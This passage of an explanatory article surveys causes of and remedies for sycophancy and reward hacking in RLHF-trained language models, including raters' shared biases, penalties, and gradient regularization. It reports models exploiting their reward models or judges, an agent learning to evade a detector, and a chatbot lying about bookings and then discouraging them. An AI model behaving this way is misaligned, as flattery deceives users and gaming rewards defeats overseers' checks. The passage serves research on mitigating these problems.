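They used these results to evaluate reward models. The usual measure is how often a reward model ranks the preferred reply first. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the overrated reply scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than the old one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of the true reward, so even this result may not hold when people judge the replies.

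### What each remedy can fix

Having five people rate each reply independently cuts the standard deviation of random errors by more than half, but it does not reduce the effect of a taste they all share. Majority voting can strengthen that effect. A majority of five is right 68 percent of the time if each rater has a 60 percent chance of choosing the correct reply, but only 32 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance. More raters therefore help least with persuasive replies to hard questions, where most people choose wrongly.

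A rater model estimates how each person rates and corrects for it. In the example where the lenient rater saw most of the Bs, fitting one number per rater and one per reply recovers the true gap of 1, because both raters scored A one point higher than B. This only works if the raters' assignments overlap, since if one had rated only As and the other only Bs, the model couldn't separate leniency from merit. An experiment in the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea of modeling how people give feedback, since the agent performed well only when it interpreted silence as its trainers meant it. But a rater model can't detect a taste that all raters share without some independent measure of merit.

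Better instructions can reduce a shared taste if raters can set it aside. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined datasets whose differences suggest that instructions matter, but the choice of raters or prompts could also explain those differences. The experimental evidence concerns AI judges. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose criteria either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria that emphasized these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

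If designers know which behavior raters wrongly favor, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false claims that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example where agreement rose to 85 percent, the penalty is 0.43 points. They didn't test it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim. Otherwise, the policy may learn to evade the detector, as an agent in REALab did.

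Williams and colleagues tried to filter the training data by using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data.

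A reward model can make errors that the raters didn't, such as giving a high score to strange formatting. Regularization limits the damage from these errors. The KL penalty keeps the policy near replies that resemble the rated ones. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalizing the squared length of the policy's gradient instead. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the reply would change the reward a lot. They argue that such peaks are often errors, since similar replies should have similar merit.

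In their experiments, this worked better than the KL penalty with both reward models and AI judges. For example, a small model learning arithmetic word problems stopped exploiting its judge. The theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out broad regions of wrong rewards. Raters' general taste for agreement probably creates such a region, because they reward many similar replies for agreeing.

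### Is it rater error or optimization pressure?

In the odds formula, optimization multiplies the raters' error by 1/τ, so the policy is distorted only when both are present. Strong optimization becomes harmful when the highest rewards belong mostly to bad replies, but it isn't harmful in itself. For example, if merit and error vary independently and normally across the starting model's replies, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, then 80 percent of every increase in the average reward is an improvement in merit, no matter how weak the penalty is.

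Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and chose the best of 4,096 replies each time. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen replies were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model chose them, compared with about 25 percent when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth did. Because the optimization was the same in both cases, the reward model's errors account for the difference of about 50 points. The remaining 25 points probably reflect cases in which none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

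A fuller experiment would vary both the raters and the strength of optimization. One group of people, without help, would compare replies to prompts containing false claims. A second group would have time and tools to check the facts, and known correct answers would supply a third set of labels. Researchers would fit a reward model to the same number of comparisons from each source, train the same starting model against each reward model at several penalty strengths, and count how often the trained models agreed with false claims they hadn't seen in training.

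If rater error is the main cause, weakening the penalty should increase agreement for the first group and reduce it for the known answers. If agreement rises even with the known answers, the cause is the reward model or the optimization. If agreement hardly changes in any condition, the starting model matters more than any of these, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest. Repeating the experiment with a starting model whose fine-tuning examples contain no unwarranted agreement would test this last explanation directly.
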